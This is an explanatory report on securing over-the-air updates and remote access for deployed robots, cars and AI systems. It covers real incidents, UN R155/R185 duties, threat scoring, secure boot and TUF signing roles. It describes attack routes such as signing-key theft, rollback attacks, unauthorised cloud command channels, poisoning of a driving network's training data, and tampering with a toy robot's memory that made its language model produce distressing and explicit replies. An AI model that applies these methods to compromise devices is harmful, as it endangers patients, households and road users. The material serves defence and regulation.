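# Cybersecurity requirements for over-the-air updates and remote access to deployed AI systems

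## What are over-the-air updates and remote access, and why do they need rules after sale?

An over-the-air update is new software, settings or model weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training) that a maker sends wirelessly to a machine already in use. Remote access is any network path that lets someone at a distance read from, command or change such a machine. Cars have had both for years. *Connected and Exposed* (Hegyi and Erdődi, 2025) lists two examples among the typical features of a modern car: a phone app that unlocks the doors or starts the engine, and updates that reach even critical vehicle systems. Vacuum cleaners, hospital robots and toys now have both too.

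Makers need the update channel mainly for repairs. *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things*, a 2021 Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document by Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, calls an update mechanism a fundamental requirement for fixing vulnerabilities and says it also lets makers change settings and add functions. But anyone who controls the channel can also use it to install harmful software.

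### A fleet of delivery robots

Suppose a company has sold 1,000 delivery robots to hospitals, where they carry medicines and linen between wards. Each robot has a camera and a navigation network, a neural network that turns the camera's images into a path around beds and people. A wheel-motor controller sets the speed of the wheels, and an emergency stop cuts their power. A radio module links the robot to the maker's back end, the servers the maker uses to store updates and keys, collect data and send commands to the fleet. The wheel-motor controller and emergency stop are safety-critical components because their failure or misuse can directly injure someone.

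Much of the vocabulary for such machines comes from cars. An electronic control unit (ECU) is a small computer that runs one function or a few, such as the brakes. The robot's wheel-motor controller is effectively an ECU. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) describes a traditional layout in which each ECU has its own job and a central gateway routes traffic among them. A gateway matters for security because it decides which messages may pass between a machine's connected parts and its control network. Newer designs gather the work into a few powerful controllers and one central computer, which makes updates easier.

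Firmware is the low-level software that controls a device's hardware. The IETF document uses the word more broadly, so one firmware image may hold code, configuration data and even a whole file system for several microcontrollers. A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker could try to get in, and every added radio, app or server enlarges it.

### The path of an update

Say the robots keep halting in front of glass doors, and the maker's engineers have retrained the navigation network to fix this. Their build server, the computer that assembles software for release, packs the source code, libraries from other suppliers and the new weights into one image. After testing the image, the engineers use a secret key to attach a digital signature, which lets a robot check that the image came from the holder of that key and that nobody has altered it since. They then upload the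 image to the back end, where a program records which version each robot runs.

At night, while robot 412 is on its charger, the back end notifies it of a newer version, and the update runs without any action by hospital staff. The radio module downloads the image over the hospital's Wi-Fi. The robot checks the signature, writes the image to a spare part of its memory, restarts from there and reports its new version number. If the restart fails, it returns to the old version.

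### The path of a command

When a nurse taps "send to pharmacy" in an app that controls robot 412, the app logs in to a cloud back end and sends the command there. The back end should check that the nurse's account has rights over that robot before passing the command on. According to *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices* (Sims, 2026), control of a smart device from outside its own Wi-Fi almost always runs through the cloud.

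One common way to do this is to use a central message server with a separate channel for each machine. The Chinese manufacturer DJI does this for its Romo robot vacuum, according to Business Standard's *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* (2026). Each machine receives messages and posts its status on its own channel. Robot 412 receives the order, plans a route and sends speed commands to the wheel-motor controller. The manufacturer's support engineers can use the same connection to view the camera feed or drive a stuck robot out of a lift.

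An update changes how a robot behaves from then on, while a command normally makes it do one thing. But a command channel that gives full control of the robot can also be used to make lasting changes, without the signature check for updates. Shark's robot vacuums had a text field called Exec_Command, and a program on the vacuum ran any command of up to 1,000 bytes sent there, with full control of the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* describes how a researcher used this in 2026 to open a session on a vacuum and get a live feed from its camera.

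### Where the AI runs

The navigation network runs on each robot, with its weights stored in the robot's memory. The robot can therefore steer without Wi-Fi, but the maker has to update 1,000 copies to change how the fleet drives.

A maker can also serve AI from a data centre. For example, the robots might answer visitors' questions with a language model too large for their own computers. Each robot would send the recorded speech to the back end and play the reply, so this function would stop working if the connection failed. The maker can replace the model once, centrally, and all 1,000 robots will answer differently at the next question. This changes the hospital's robots without an over-the-air update in the strict sense, because no software image is sent to them and they don't check a signature.

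Many products run partly on the device and partly on remote servers, such as a robot that steers with its own network but talks through a remote one. DJI's Romo does most of its cleaning autonomously, but some of its sensor data is stored on the company's servers, as Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* explains. An attacker may be able to change how such a product behaves without touching its firmware. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) recounts how the researcher Sammy Azdoufal remotely altered the stored memory of a reporter's toy robot, which changed its language model's replies. The toy then claimed that the reporter's parents had died in a car accident. Some of its safeguards held, and it still warned against getting into a stranger's car. In a later test, after the reporter reconnected it to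 the internet, it gave sexually explicit commands.

### Where an attacker could act

The first opening is the build process. If someone adds code before the engineers sign the update, the genuine signature will cover that code too. Outside libraries carry the same danger because the maker signs them along with its own code. Market Business News' *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* reports that researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology scanned 20 automotive-related code repositories and found 827 vulnerable libraries. Some of those libraries may never run in a vehicle in an exploitable form, so the figure does not measure how many cars are open to attack.

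An attacker who copies the signing key doesn't need access to the build server. They can sign their own software image, and every robot that trusts the key will accept it as the maker's if they can deliver it. The obvious way to deliver it is through the back end. Even without the key, an intruder there can send commands, watch through the cameras or hold back repairs. The Gothenburg and Chalmers team also reviewed 413 automotive flaws reported between 2022 and September 2024, and found that the share in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled from an earlier period. That share depends on what people look for and report as well as on which flaws exist, but the increase suggests that a growing part of a car's attack surface lies outside the car.

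Attacks through remote access can come from inside the local network. TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety* describes a 2026 flaw in the software of Universal Robots' factory arms. If an arm's remote-control service was on, anyone who could reach it over the local network could run commands on the robot without logging in. The company does not intend its robots to be reachable from the internet, and corporate firewalls usually block such access, but an attacker could have reached an arm through an infected workstation on the same factory network.

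The code that receives updates on a device can also be vulnerable. In August 2026, the Zero Day Initiative's *Amazon Smart Plug OTA Update Process Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) disclosed that the plug failed to check incoming update data properly, which let a network-adjacent attacker run code on it without logging in.

A support engineer with a password to the fleet console is also a risk, because the engineer can be careless, bribed or angry, and anyone who steals the password can do whatever the engineer can. Fortune (2026) reports that credential theft is the leading technique against cloud management systems, cited by 67% of organisations that had suffered cloud attacks.

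### One back end, every robot

To tamper with a delivery robot by hand, someone has to walk up to it, open the casing and connect a cable. Tampering with the whole fleet this way means repeating those steps 1,000 times, in many buildings, without being challenged by staff. But exploiting a vulnerability in the back end takes about the same effort whether ten robots are connected to it or ten thousand.

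Azdoufal found this by accident in February 2026, some months before his work on the toy. He wanted to drive his own Romo with a PlayStation controller and wrote an app that logged in to DJI's servers with a valid token. The encryption had not failed, but the servers had no rule about which account could listen to which channel, so the token gave him access to about 6,700 vacuums in 24 countries. He could steer them and see through their cameras. The same back end also served portable power stations, which brought the number of exposed devices to more than 10,000, by Sims's account.

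The Shark case shows that physical tampering with one robot can become an attack on the whole fleet if the secrets stored in that robot also give access to others. Each vacuum carried a certificate, a digital identity card for Amazon's cloud, and SharkNinja, the manufacturer, had not restricted each certificate to its own vacuum. A certificate from one vacuum could therefore send commands to others in the same Amazon cloud region. Tom's Hardware reports that in 24 hours the researcher counted 1,517,605 serial numbers in one region, of which 673,816 replied to a probe. He took over only vacuums he had bought himself, so these figures indicate how many vacuums an attacker might have reached.

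Hospitals have had a real fleet much like the invented one. Aethon's TUG is a mobile robot that navigates hospitals using a built-in map and sensors (Paganini, 2022, *JekyllBot:5 flaws allow hacking TUG autonomous mobile robots in hospitals*). According to *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, an advisory from the US government's cyber security agency, CISA, an attacker with no account could connect to the server that commands the robots and take control of them. CISA rated that flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. HIT Consultant (2022) wrote that attackers could have driven robots into staff and visitors. CISA knew of no public exploit for the flaws. Aethon checked every location where the server was in use, which suggests that hospitals had their own servers. If so, a break-in at one would have reached only that hospital's robots.

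Central control also helps the defender. DJI and SharkNinja both fixed their vulnerabilities on the server side, so owners didn't have to install anything. Fixing the TUG took several patches at each customer hospital, including one that replaced firmware.

### Why the risk grows after sale

A robot that passes every test on the day of delivery becomes less secure over time because people keep finding flaws in it. The Universal Robots flaw affected every version of the PolyScope 5 software before 5.25.1, so customers were running the flawed software before anyone published a warning. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a database of publicly disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that, in the database's first results,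 an attacker could use 897 of the 1,134 assessed flaws over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required touching the hardware. Of 255 flaws specific to robots, 127 had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of flaws in AI software. Some of the remaining robot flaws may have fixes that nobody has documented.

A security fix also has to reach the deployed product. Business Motoring's *Software-defined vehicles risk cyberattack, safety systems cannot be fixed remotely* describes PerfektBlue, a set of flaws in a Bluetooth component that several carmakers bought from a supplier. The supplier had a fix in September 2024, but it had to pass through the maker of the dashboard unit and then the carmaker before it reached dealers, and some cars may still have lacked it almost a year later. The account comes from the eSync Alliance, an industry group concerned with over-the-air updates, which has an interest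 in promoting them. The group adds that many brake and steering controllers get new software only in a workshop, or never.

A key can also become unsafe while the robot is still in use, either because it leaks or because the cryptography behind it becomes easier to break. On 2 December 2026, shortly after AI companies disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems in use, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to cryptography that would withstand quantum computers. But in a joint statement, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports.

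For a robot fleet, the most important items on the NSA's list are the signatures on firmware and the roots of trust built into the hardware. Once a buyer has the equipment, these can be hard to change, and sometimes nobody can change them at all, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. A root of trust is the key or code a device relies on first when checking whether other software is genuine. Engineers deliberately make it hard to alter, so it cannot easily be replaced when cryptographic methods change. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) mentions a US executive order that sets a 2031 deadline for moving digital signatures on high-value systems to the new methods. The order was not written for hospital robots, but one bought this winter and kept for ten years would still be in use in 2036, five years after the deadline.

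Attackers learn from each published case, and their tools improve. Azdoufal wrote his DJI app with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in a test Anthropic published in December 2026, its Claude models found 11 of 21 known historical bugs when researchers pointed them at the code without hints. Makers can run the same search on their own products, and some do. If a maker stops looking, attackers can still use the improved tools to find bugs in its robots.

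The hospital can do little about most of this. It can keep the robots behind a firewall and off the open internet, as CISA advised TUG's users, but only the maker can write and sign a patch, and the maker has already been paid. SharkNinja's published policy promised researchers regular updates until it had resolved a flaw. It received the report on 1 March 2026, missed its own July date for a fix, and fixed the flaw on 20 July, around the day the researcher's method became news. Only a few of the 16 standards and regulations that Hegyi and Erdődi compared for connected cars legally bind manufacturers. One of them is UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which makes cyber security a condition of selling a car. Its annex lists 69 attack routes or risks, by the count in VicOne's *What is UN R155?*, including back-end servers and update procedures.

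## What must a carmaker do about cyber risk over a vehicle's life?

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the EU, it must show an authority how it will handle cyber attacks and then keep reporting on them afterwards. Both duties come from UNECE's UN Regulation No. 155, or R155. R155 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's type approvals. A type approval is an authority's decision that a vehicle design meets the rules and may go on sale.

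R155 covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers and motorcycles that have at least one electronic control unit. In the EU, it has applied to newly approved types since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* by the Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority. Small-series manufacturers got two more years.

### The company first, then the car

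The authority first examines the maker's cyber security management system (CSMS), the processes and responsibilities through which the company handles cyber risk. The maker submits documents describing the system and signs a declaration that the processes are in place. The Vehicle Certification Agency also interviews people at the company, which is unusual in a field where approval has traditionally meant testing hardware. If the maker passes the audit, it receives a certificate valid for up to three years. The authority may check again at any time, and it must withdraw the certificate if the company no longer meets the requirements.

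A maker with a valid certificate can apply for approval of a vehicle type. It has to identify the critical elements of the design and assess the risks to each, including risks from interactions between them and from outside systems such as the back end. It must then protect the vehicle against those risks and test the protection. The authority reads the documents and tests a sample of the protective measures on a real vehicle, concentrating on the risks the maker rated as high. The authority must refuse approval if the maker skipped any of the threats in the regulation's Annex 5, left an identified risk without proportionate protection, tested too little or supplied too little information.

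A vehicle test can only show how well the design resists attacks known at the time. The company audit checks whether the carmaker will notice a new flaw years later and have the means to fix it. Under R155, if the company's certificate expires or the authority withdraws it, every vehicle type that relied on it comes up for review and may lose its approval. A carmaker with poor processes could therefore lose permission to sell several models at once.

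Suppliers write much of a car's software but can't obtain approval under R155. The carmaker has to find out what risks its suppliers bring and pass security requirements down to them, usually by contract. The Vehicle Certification Agency warns suppliers that these requirements may differ between carmakers.

### Three phases and eight processes

R155 divides a vehicle type's life into a development phase, which ends with approval, a production phase, and a post-production phase. The last one runs until no vehicle of the type is still operating. The CSMS has to apply to all three, and paragraph 7.2.2.2 lists the processes it must contain:

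- (a) managing cyber security within the organisation;
- (b) identifying risks to vehicle types, with Annex 5 as the minimum list;
- (c) assessing, categorising and treating those risks;
- (d) verifying that the company manages them appropriately;
- (e) testing the cyber security of a vehicle type;
- (f) keeping the risk assessment current;
- (g) monitoring for attacks, threats and vulnerabilities, responding to them, and checking whether existing protections still work;
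- (h) providing data with which people can analyse attempted or successful attacks.

Most engineering firms would do something like (a) to (e) for any complicated product. The carmaker must also keep the assessment current, continue monitoring and supply data for analysis as long as the cars are in use.

The carmaker's monitoring must be continual and include vehicles after their first registration. Relying on reports from researchers would not be enough, because the maker must also be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs, while respecting drivers' privacy and consent. Each vehicle type must have measures to detect and prevent attacks, support the maker's monitoring and preserve evidence for later analysis.

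R155 requires the maker to mitigate threats and vulnerabilities that need a response "within a reasonable timeframe", without setting a number of days. The time depends on how the company has categorised the risk, so a flaw that lets a stranger disable the brakes should be fixed sooner than one that exposes saved radio stations. A fixed deadline would be hard to write, because one repair may involve changing a server setting and another may require a new brake controller. But without one, the auditor has to judge what is reasonable. SharkNinja took more than four months to close the hole in its robot vacuums, and a carmaker could not determine from R155 whether that is too long.

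The maker must report what its monitoring has found, including new attacks, at least once a year, "or more frequently if relevant". It must also confirm that its protections are still effective and describe any further action it has taken. The authority verifies the information and can order the maker to fix any protections that no longer work. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the certificate. R155 sets no deadline in hours or days for reporting a single serious attack to the authority.

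### A stolen signing key

Annex 5 pairs threats with countermeasures. One threat, item 12.4, is that someone steals or misuses a software provider's cryptographic keys to make a false update look valid. If a carmaker has 200,000 cars of one type on the road, and all of them accept updates signed with the same key, someone with that key could make a false update look valid to every car.

The maker has to consider this threat in its risk assessment because it is on the list. Its engineers would work out who can use the key, where copies of it exist and whether any supplier signs software with its own key. They would also consider what an attacker could do with the key, which includes injuring people if the car's brake software can be changed over the air.

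The listed countermeasure, M11, is to put security controls on key storage. Elsewhere, the annex gives the hardware security module as an example, a device that stores a key and signs with it internally so that nobody has to copy the key out. Oddly, the annex lists M11 for this threat among the measures for vehicles, although the maker or a supplier holds the signing key. A different part contains the measures for back-end servers, which cover dishonest staff, break-ins over the internet and physical access. A sensible maker would apply all of them to its signing system.

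These measures make theft less likely, but Annex 5 has no entry for replacing a stolen key in 200,000 cars. R155's general rule could fill this gap, because it requires the maker to find a sufficient measure when a listed one is not enough. A strict auditor could use this rule to insist on a way of replacing keys, though a more lenient one could accept a well-guarded module.

The authority can then test whether a car refuses an update with an altered file or a signature from the wrong key. No test on the car can show how well the maker guards the correct signing key, so that evidence has to come from the audit of the company.

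If someone steals the key, the maker may notice, for example, a signature in the signing system's log that matches no release, or cars reporting a software version it never published. The maker shouldn't rely on version reports alone, because an attacker who controls a car's software might falsify them. The maker also has to find out which cars installed the false update, and the data that R155 requires for analysing attacks can help with this.

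The maker would first stop deliveries and block the attacker's route to the cars. It then has to get clean software to the affected cars and a new trusted key to every car of the type, including those that never received the false update, because they all still accept the stolen key. It must also revise its risk assessment and should include the theft in its next report to the authority.

### How engineers score the threat

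R155 requires a risk assessment but doesn't prescribe a method. Carmakers can use ISO/SAE 21434 for this, a 2021 standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles that the Vehicle Certification Agency says maps closely to R155. The regulation mentions the standard only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know.

The standard's method is called threat analysis and risk assessment. Engineers list what needs protecting, such as the brake software, and describe how someone could damage it. They rate the impact on road users in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy) from negligible to severe. Then they trace the steps an attacker would have to take and rate how feasible those steps are. Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5, with 5 the highest. Finally, the company decides whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share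 it (with an insurer, for instance) or accept it.

One way to rate an attack's feasibility is to give it points for what it requires, with more points for a harder attack. On the example scale in the standard's annex, a total of up to 13 counts as high feasibility, 14 to 19 as medium, 20 to 24 as low, and 25 or more as very low. The table applies this scale to the theft of the signing key from two invented carmakers, one careless and one careful.

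| What the attacker needs | Key on an ordinary build server | Key in a hardware security module |
|---|---|---|
| Time | up to a month: 4 | up to six months: 17 |
| Skill | proficient: 3 | expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | restricted: 3 | confidential: 7 |
| Opportunity | easy: 1 | moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | specialised: 4 |
| Total | 11 | 38 |
| Attack feasibility | high | very low |
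| Risk value if the impact is severe | 5 | 2 |

False brake software can kill, so the safety impact is severe in both columns. In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact scores 5 when feasibility is high and 2 when it is very low. Moving the key into the module therefore lowers the threat's score from the top of the scale nearly to the bottom, and the maker can show the auditor both scores to justify buying the module.

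The numbers are less exact than they look. If the careless company's engineers changed only their estimate of how long the theft would take, from up to one month to up to six months, the total would rise from 11 to 24. Feasibility would drop to low and the risk value to 3. Nobody can measure how long a theft that hasn't happened would take, so a company that wants a lower risk value can easily get one by choosing a longer estimate.

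A bigger difficulty for connected fleets is that the highest rating on the safety scale is for life-threatening or fatal injuries, regardless of how many cars are affected. An attack that could kill the people in one car gets the same rating as an attack that could do so in 200,000 cars. The standard allows a company to add impact categories, and the number of vehicles a single attack could reach would be a good one. A scorer who leaves it out may rate the theft of a fleet key much like the theft of a key to one car.

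Scores also go out of date. Once a thief has the key, an attack no longer requires the months of work listed in the right-hand column, and its feasibility may be high for anyone who can deliver an update to the cars. A maker that had not updated its assessment since approval would still list a score of 2. Process (f), keeping the assessment current, is meant for such cases.

### After the last car leaves the factory

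If a model goes out of production in 2030 and some of its cars are still on the road in 2055, the model is still in the post-production phase as R155 defines it, and the maker's CSMS must still cover those cars. R155 does not end this duty after ten or fifteen years. The ten-year period in the text applies only to the approval documents, which the authority and the maker must keep for at least ten years after production stops.

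R155 does not guarantee owners 25 years of updates. It requires the carmaker to have processes that mitigate threats, and it defines a mitigation as a measure that reduces risk. New software is one such measure, but so is switching off the phone app for an old model or permanently disconnecting the car from the back end. Either of these could satisfy the regulation while the owner loses functions that were part of the purchase. EU law on many other connected products starts from a minimum of five years of security support. R155 sets no number of years and does not require a carmaker to tell buyers how long updates will last, so buyers have to rely on whatever the carmaker chooses to promise.

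ISO/SAE 21434 is hard to reconcile with R155's open-ended phase. Its chapter on the end of cybersecurity support requires a company to have a procedure for telling customers when it decides to stop. The standard therefore treats ending support as an ordinary business decision, whereas under R155 the duty lasts until the last car is gone. A carmaker could try to comply with both by ending updates while continuing to monitor, but monitoring will eventually find a flaw that only an update can fix.

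Governments are unsure how firm the duty is. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rule-making, Germany asked the UN's vehicle-rule bodies in May 2026 for guidance on the legal basis for requirements that continue after production ends, and on which authority they are meant for. Germany's examples included R155's post-production phase and UN Regulation No. 171 on driver assistance, under which makers report each year only until production is discontinued.

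The penalty for breaking R155 is the loss of approvals and certificates. This gives a large carmaker that wants to sell new cars a good reason to look after its old models as well, but it has little effect on a company that has stopped making cars. Germany also asked what happens to safety when a manufacturer closes and can no longer do what the rules require after sale. R155's text does not cover this case or provide for another company to take over the keys, the servers or the monitoring.

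Other companies also alter vehicles after they leave the original maker, for example by turning a van into an ambulance. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) describes new guidance under which a conversion relevant to cyber security needs a new approval unless the converter has clear evidence that the original approval is still valid. The UN working party on automated and connected vehicles adopted the guidance in September 2026, and its parent body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, is due to consider it in March 2027.

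### Cars that drive themselves

R155 does not distinguish between ordinary code and a neural network. Annex 5 uses the term "vehicle data/code", which is broad enough to include a network's weights. The regulation covers any car with an electronic control unit, whether a person or an AI system drives it, so a driverless taxi in a country that applies R155 already has to meet it.

UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) adds rules for the driving system itself. The World Forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, together with a parallel text for countries outside the 1958 treaty, including the United States, China and Canada. R185 is not yet in force. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members that they had six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than one-fifth do. It can therefore take effect no earlier than the end of January 2027. CTV News' *First global rules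 adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a working party official told AFP he expected it to enter into force that month.

R185 applies to systems that can perform the entire driving task under defined conditions, including those that hand control back to a person when the conditions end. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists its main duties: an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system, proof that the system poses no unreasonable risk, continuous monitoring and reporting on the road, and a recorder for safety-relevant data. The proof is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the co-chair of the group that drafted R185 said it relies more on these instruments than on strict pass-fail tests. R155 takes a similar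 approach, requiring a company audit and continued monitoring after sale.

R185 appears to rely on the older regulations for cyber security. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, notes that driving systems must include cyber security and software update capabilities. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* adds that the parallel GTR treats cyber security as a duty for the vehicle's whole life, consistent with R155 and with UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates. AUTOCRYPT works in automotive security, so it has an interest in how far these duties extend.

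R155 and R185 overlap in the reports that makers send after sale. Under an earlier draft of R185's guidance document, makers would have had to report a compromised safety-relevant control unit. The wording proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have them report any cyber security threat identified to such a unit, with reporting aligned to R155 where that applies. Makers would then have to report a serious weakness before anyone had exploited it. Authorities would learn far more from this than from a list of successful attacks, provided they have enough staff to read the reports.

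Neither the wide wording of Annex 5 nor the link to R155 addresses risks specific to AI. For example, the annex has no entry for tampered training data. Someone who poisons the data before training doesn't have to touch the car or steal a key. Item 12.3, which covers software manipulated before the update process, might apply, but the only countermeasure it lists is a secure update procedure, which would deliver the poisoned network intact. In September 2026, the UN group responsible for R155 invited its members to consider a general refresh of Annex 5, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the minutes.

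In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a separate AI management system alongside the existing systems for safety, cyber security and updates, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It would cover training data, model development, testing, control of changes and monitoring on the road. The Dutch paper presents it as a way to avoid AI-specific tests for each product and new approval for each model update. This would suit carmakers that retrain their models often, but authorities would depend even more on auditing carmakers' processes, which they cannot easily check against results.

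Japan raised a different worry the same month, about cars in which a single AI model does everything from reading the camera images to choosing the manoeuvre. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a model's behaviour or find the root cause of an accident. The same problem would affect a cyber investigation under R155. If a car swerves for no visible reason, the maker has to establish whether someone attacked it or the model made a mistake, and with a single opaque model the logs may not be enough to tell.

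China's GB 44495, a mandatory national standard for vehicle cyber security, also requires a management system, but it itself sets out more of the technical requirements and test methods. This gives carmakers less freedom but a clearer idea of what they must do to pass. A separate Chinese standard for automated driving, GB 44721, takes effect for new vehicle types on 1 July 2027 and for all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. India's draft rules are based on its AIS-189 standard, which follows R155's model of checking both the company and the vehicle.

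### Do the rules work?

R155 has changed what carmakers sell. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because the car's older electronics did not meet the new requirements, and redesigning them for a model near the end of its life would have cost too much. So the rules keep some weakly protected designs off the market, but the cars already sold stayed on the road.

The rules were easier for other old designs. If a type received its first R155 approval before July 2024, and the maker could show that it could not have developed the type under a CSMS, the maker only had to show that it had given cyber security adequate consideration. It could also replace a listed countermeasure that was not technically feasible. These allowances also cover later extensions of the same approval, so a car built today may still benefit from them. Any comparison of cars from before and after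 R155 would have to separate these types from those designed under the full rules.

The strongest evidence about enforcement is a case that Germany reported in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. R155 requires a valid company certificate for each type approval, but it does not expressly require the same authority to issue both. In the German report, one authority had issued the certificate and another the type approval, and Germany said that this had caused problems with assessment and enforcement.

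When one authority certifies the carmaker and another approves the car, the second may never have examined the company. The yearly report goes to "the Approval Authority", so each could assume that the other is reading it. Only the authority that issued the certificate can withdraw it. A carmaker might also choose a less demanding authority. To address differences in strictness, R155 requires each authority to tell the others, at least 14 days before its first approval, what minimum level of performance it expects for each requirement. The others can comment, and a UN working party has to settle any remaining disagreements. This should narrow the differences over time, but only if authorities read and challenge each other's methods.

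In May, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK proposed making a management-system certificate from another authority a ground for refusing approval (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R155 and R156*, 2026). The associations of carmakers, suppliers, and trailer and body builders objected. They argued that the proposal would lead to multiple approvals of the same system, because a management system covers a whole company and many carmakers obtain approvals from several authorities. They also said the legal consequences of a challenge to one of the certificates were unresolved. Their alternative would let two authorities agree to share a certificate and record the agreement in the approval documents (GlobalAutoRegs, *Position on GRVA/2026/30*, 2026). An earlier industry draft would also have sent the yearly report to every authority involved.

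The industry's concern about duplicate audits is reasonable, and sharing the reports would solve much of the information problem. The authority that approved the car would still have no power over the certificate, though it could withdraw its own approval. The UN group discussed this on 3 September 2026 but did not reach consensus. Later that month, the working party adopted guidance on converted vehicles that already assumes a same-authority requirement. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, one passage limits the requirement to the manufacturer holding the approval, so a converter may go to a different authority.

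None of this shows whether attackers now succeed less often. Hegyi and Erdődi compared the texts of standards and regulations, which can identify missing topics but can't measure what happens to cars. The Gothenburg and Chalmers count of automotive flaws ended in September 2024, about two months after R155 began to apply to existing types in the EU, too soon to show much effect on those types.

In the PerfektBlue case, some cars may have waited almost a year for a supplier's Bluetooth fix. This is more telling evidence, though it is only one case. R155 requires carmakers to manage their dependence on suppliers and to mitigate flaws within a reasonable time. Either the delay counted as reasonable, the duty did not apply to those cars, or it applied but did not prevent an unreasonable delay. Some of the cars may predate the rules.

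To judge R155 properly, researchers would need to know how long each serious flaw went unfixed, what share of the affected cars received the fix, and how often authorities ordered a remedy or withdrew a certificate. They would need these figures both for cars approved under the full rules and for older ones. Carmakers and authorities probably hold much of this information, because carmakers' yearly reports must describe new attacks and confirm that protections still work. But the reports go to the authority, and R155 does not require anyone to publish them, even as totals.

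## How does a device check that an update is genuine?

R155 requires carmakers to guard against false updates but does not prescribe how a car should recognise one. Engineers have added checks in layers because each one stops only some attacks. The examples in this section use Robot 412 from the invented hospital fleet, which is now running version 7 of its software.

### From a hash to a version counter

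A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If robot 412 knows the correct hash of version 8, it can compare it with the hash of the file it downloaded. This detects a download corrupted by a bad Wi-Fi connection, but it does not stop an attacker who can replace both the file and the published hash.

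A public-key signature solves that problem. The maker's engineers sign the image's hash with a private key that they keep secret, and every robot holds the matching public key to check the signature. But the signature shows only that someone with the private key signed the image at some point, so it is still valid if a thief signed the image or if the image is three years old.

The robot must also hold the right public key. An attacker who can write to its storage could replace the key with their own, and the robot would then accept whatever they signed. The root of trust prevents this. The factory burns the key, or more often its hash, into fuses, which are tiny links in the chip that nobody can restore afterwards. The code for the first check sits in read-only memory for the same reason. The rest of the storage doesn't have this protection, so an intruder who gets full control through a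 flaw like the one in Shark's vacuums can still overwrite the navigation program after the robot has checked and installed it.

Secure boot therefore repeats the check at every start. The read-only code checks the boot loader, the small program that starts the others. The boot loader checks the operating system, which in turn checks the applications and the network's weights. Each stage runs only if its signature is valid. NSA (2025) guidance for ordinary computers describes the role of secure boot as constraining which programs can run during start-up. An altered navigation program would fail this check at the next restart. Secure boot would not detect an attacker who exploits a bug in a running program and stays in working memory, and although a restart would remove the attacker, the bug would remain.

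The hardware that checks updates can also have flaws. In December 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported that Claude had found one in Caliptra, an open-source design for a security chip. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a patch exists. A maker can't patch a flaw in read-only code on robots it has already sold.

Secure boot would also accept an older version of the software, because the maker signed that too. If version 5 let strangers log in and version 7 fixed this, an attacker could reinstall version 5 and use the flaw. This is called a rollback attack. To prevent it, the maker puts a release number inside the signed image, and the chip keeps a counter that can only go up. The boot loader refuses any image whose number is below the counter.

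The counter makes it harder to restore an earlier version. If it goes to 8 as soon as the robot installs version 8, and version 8 then fails to start, the robot will also reject version 7 and won't start. The robot should raise the counter only after the new version has run properly for a while, though until then an attacker can still reinstall version 7. The counter also can't show that version 8 exists if nobody delivers it.

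### Separate keys for separate jobs

A maker with one signing key has no good place to keep it. An intruder can steal the key from a networked server or use it there. Keeping it in a safe protects it well, but someone has to fetch it for every signature, so the back end can't give each robot a signed answer every day about whether it is up to date. The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for update systems, divides the signing among four roles with separate keys. Each role signs small metadata files, which describe the images. The lifetimes below are typical, but a maker can set others.

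| Role | What its metadata contains | Where the key usually is | How long a signed file lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys and thresholds of all four roles | Offline | About a year |
| Targets | The hash and size of every available image | Offline | Months |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Offline or online | Days or weeks |
| Timestamp | The version of the latest snapshot file | Online | About a day |

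When robot 412 looks for an update, it first fetches any newer root file, then the timestamp, snapshot and targets files. It checks the signatures on each and rejects any file that has expired or has a lower version number than the last one it accepted. It then downloads the image and compares its hash with the one in the targets file. The snapshot file prevents an attacker from combining a new list for one part of the robot with an old list for another.

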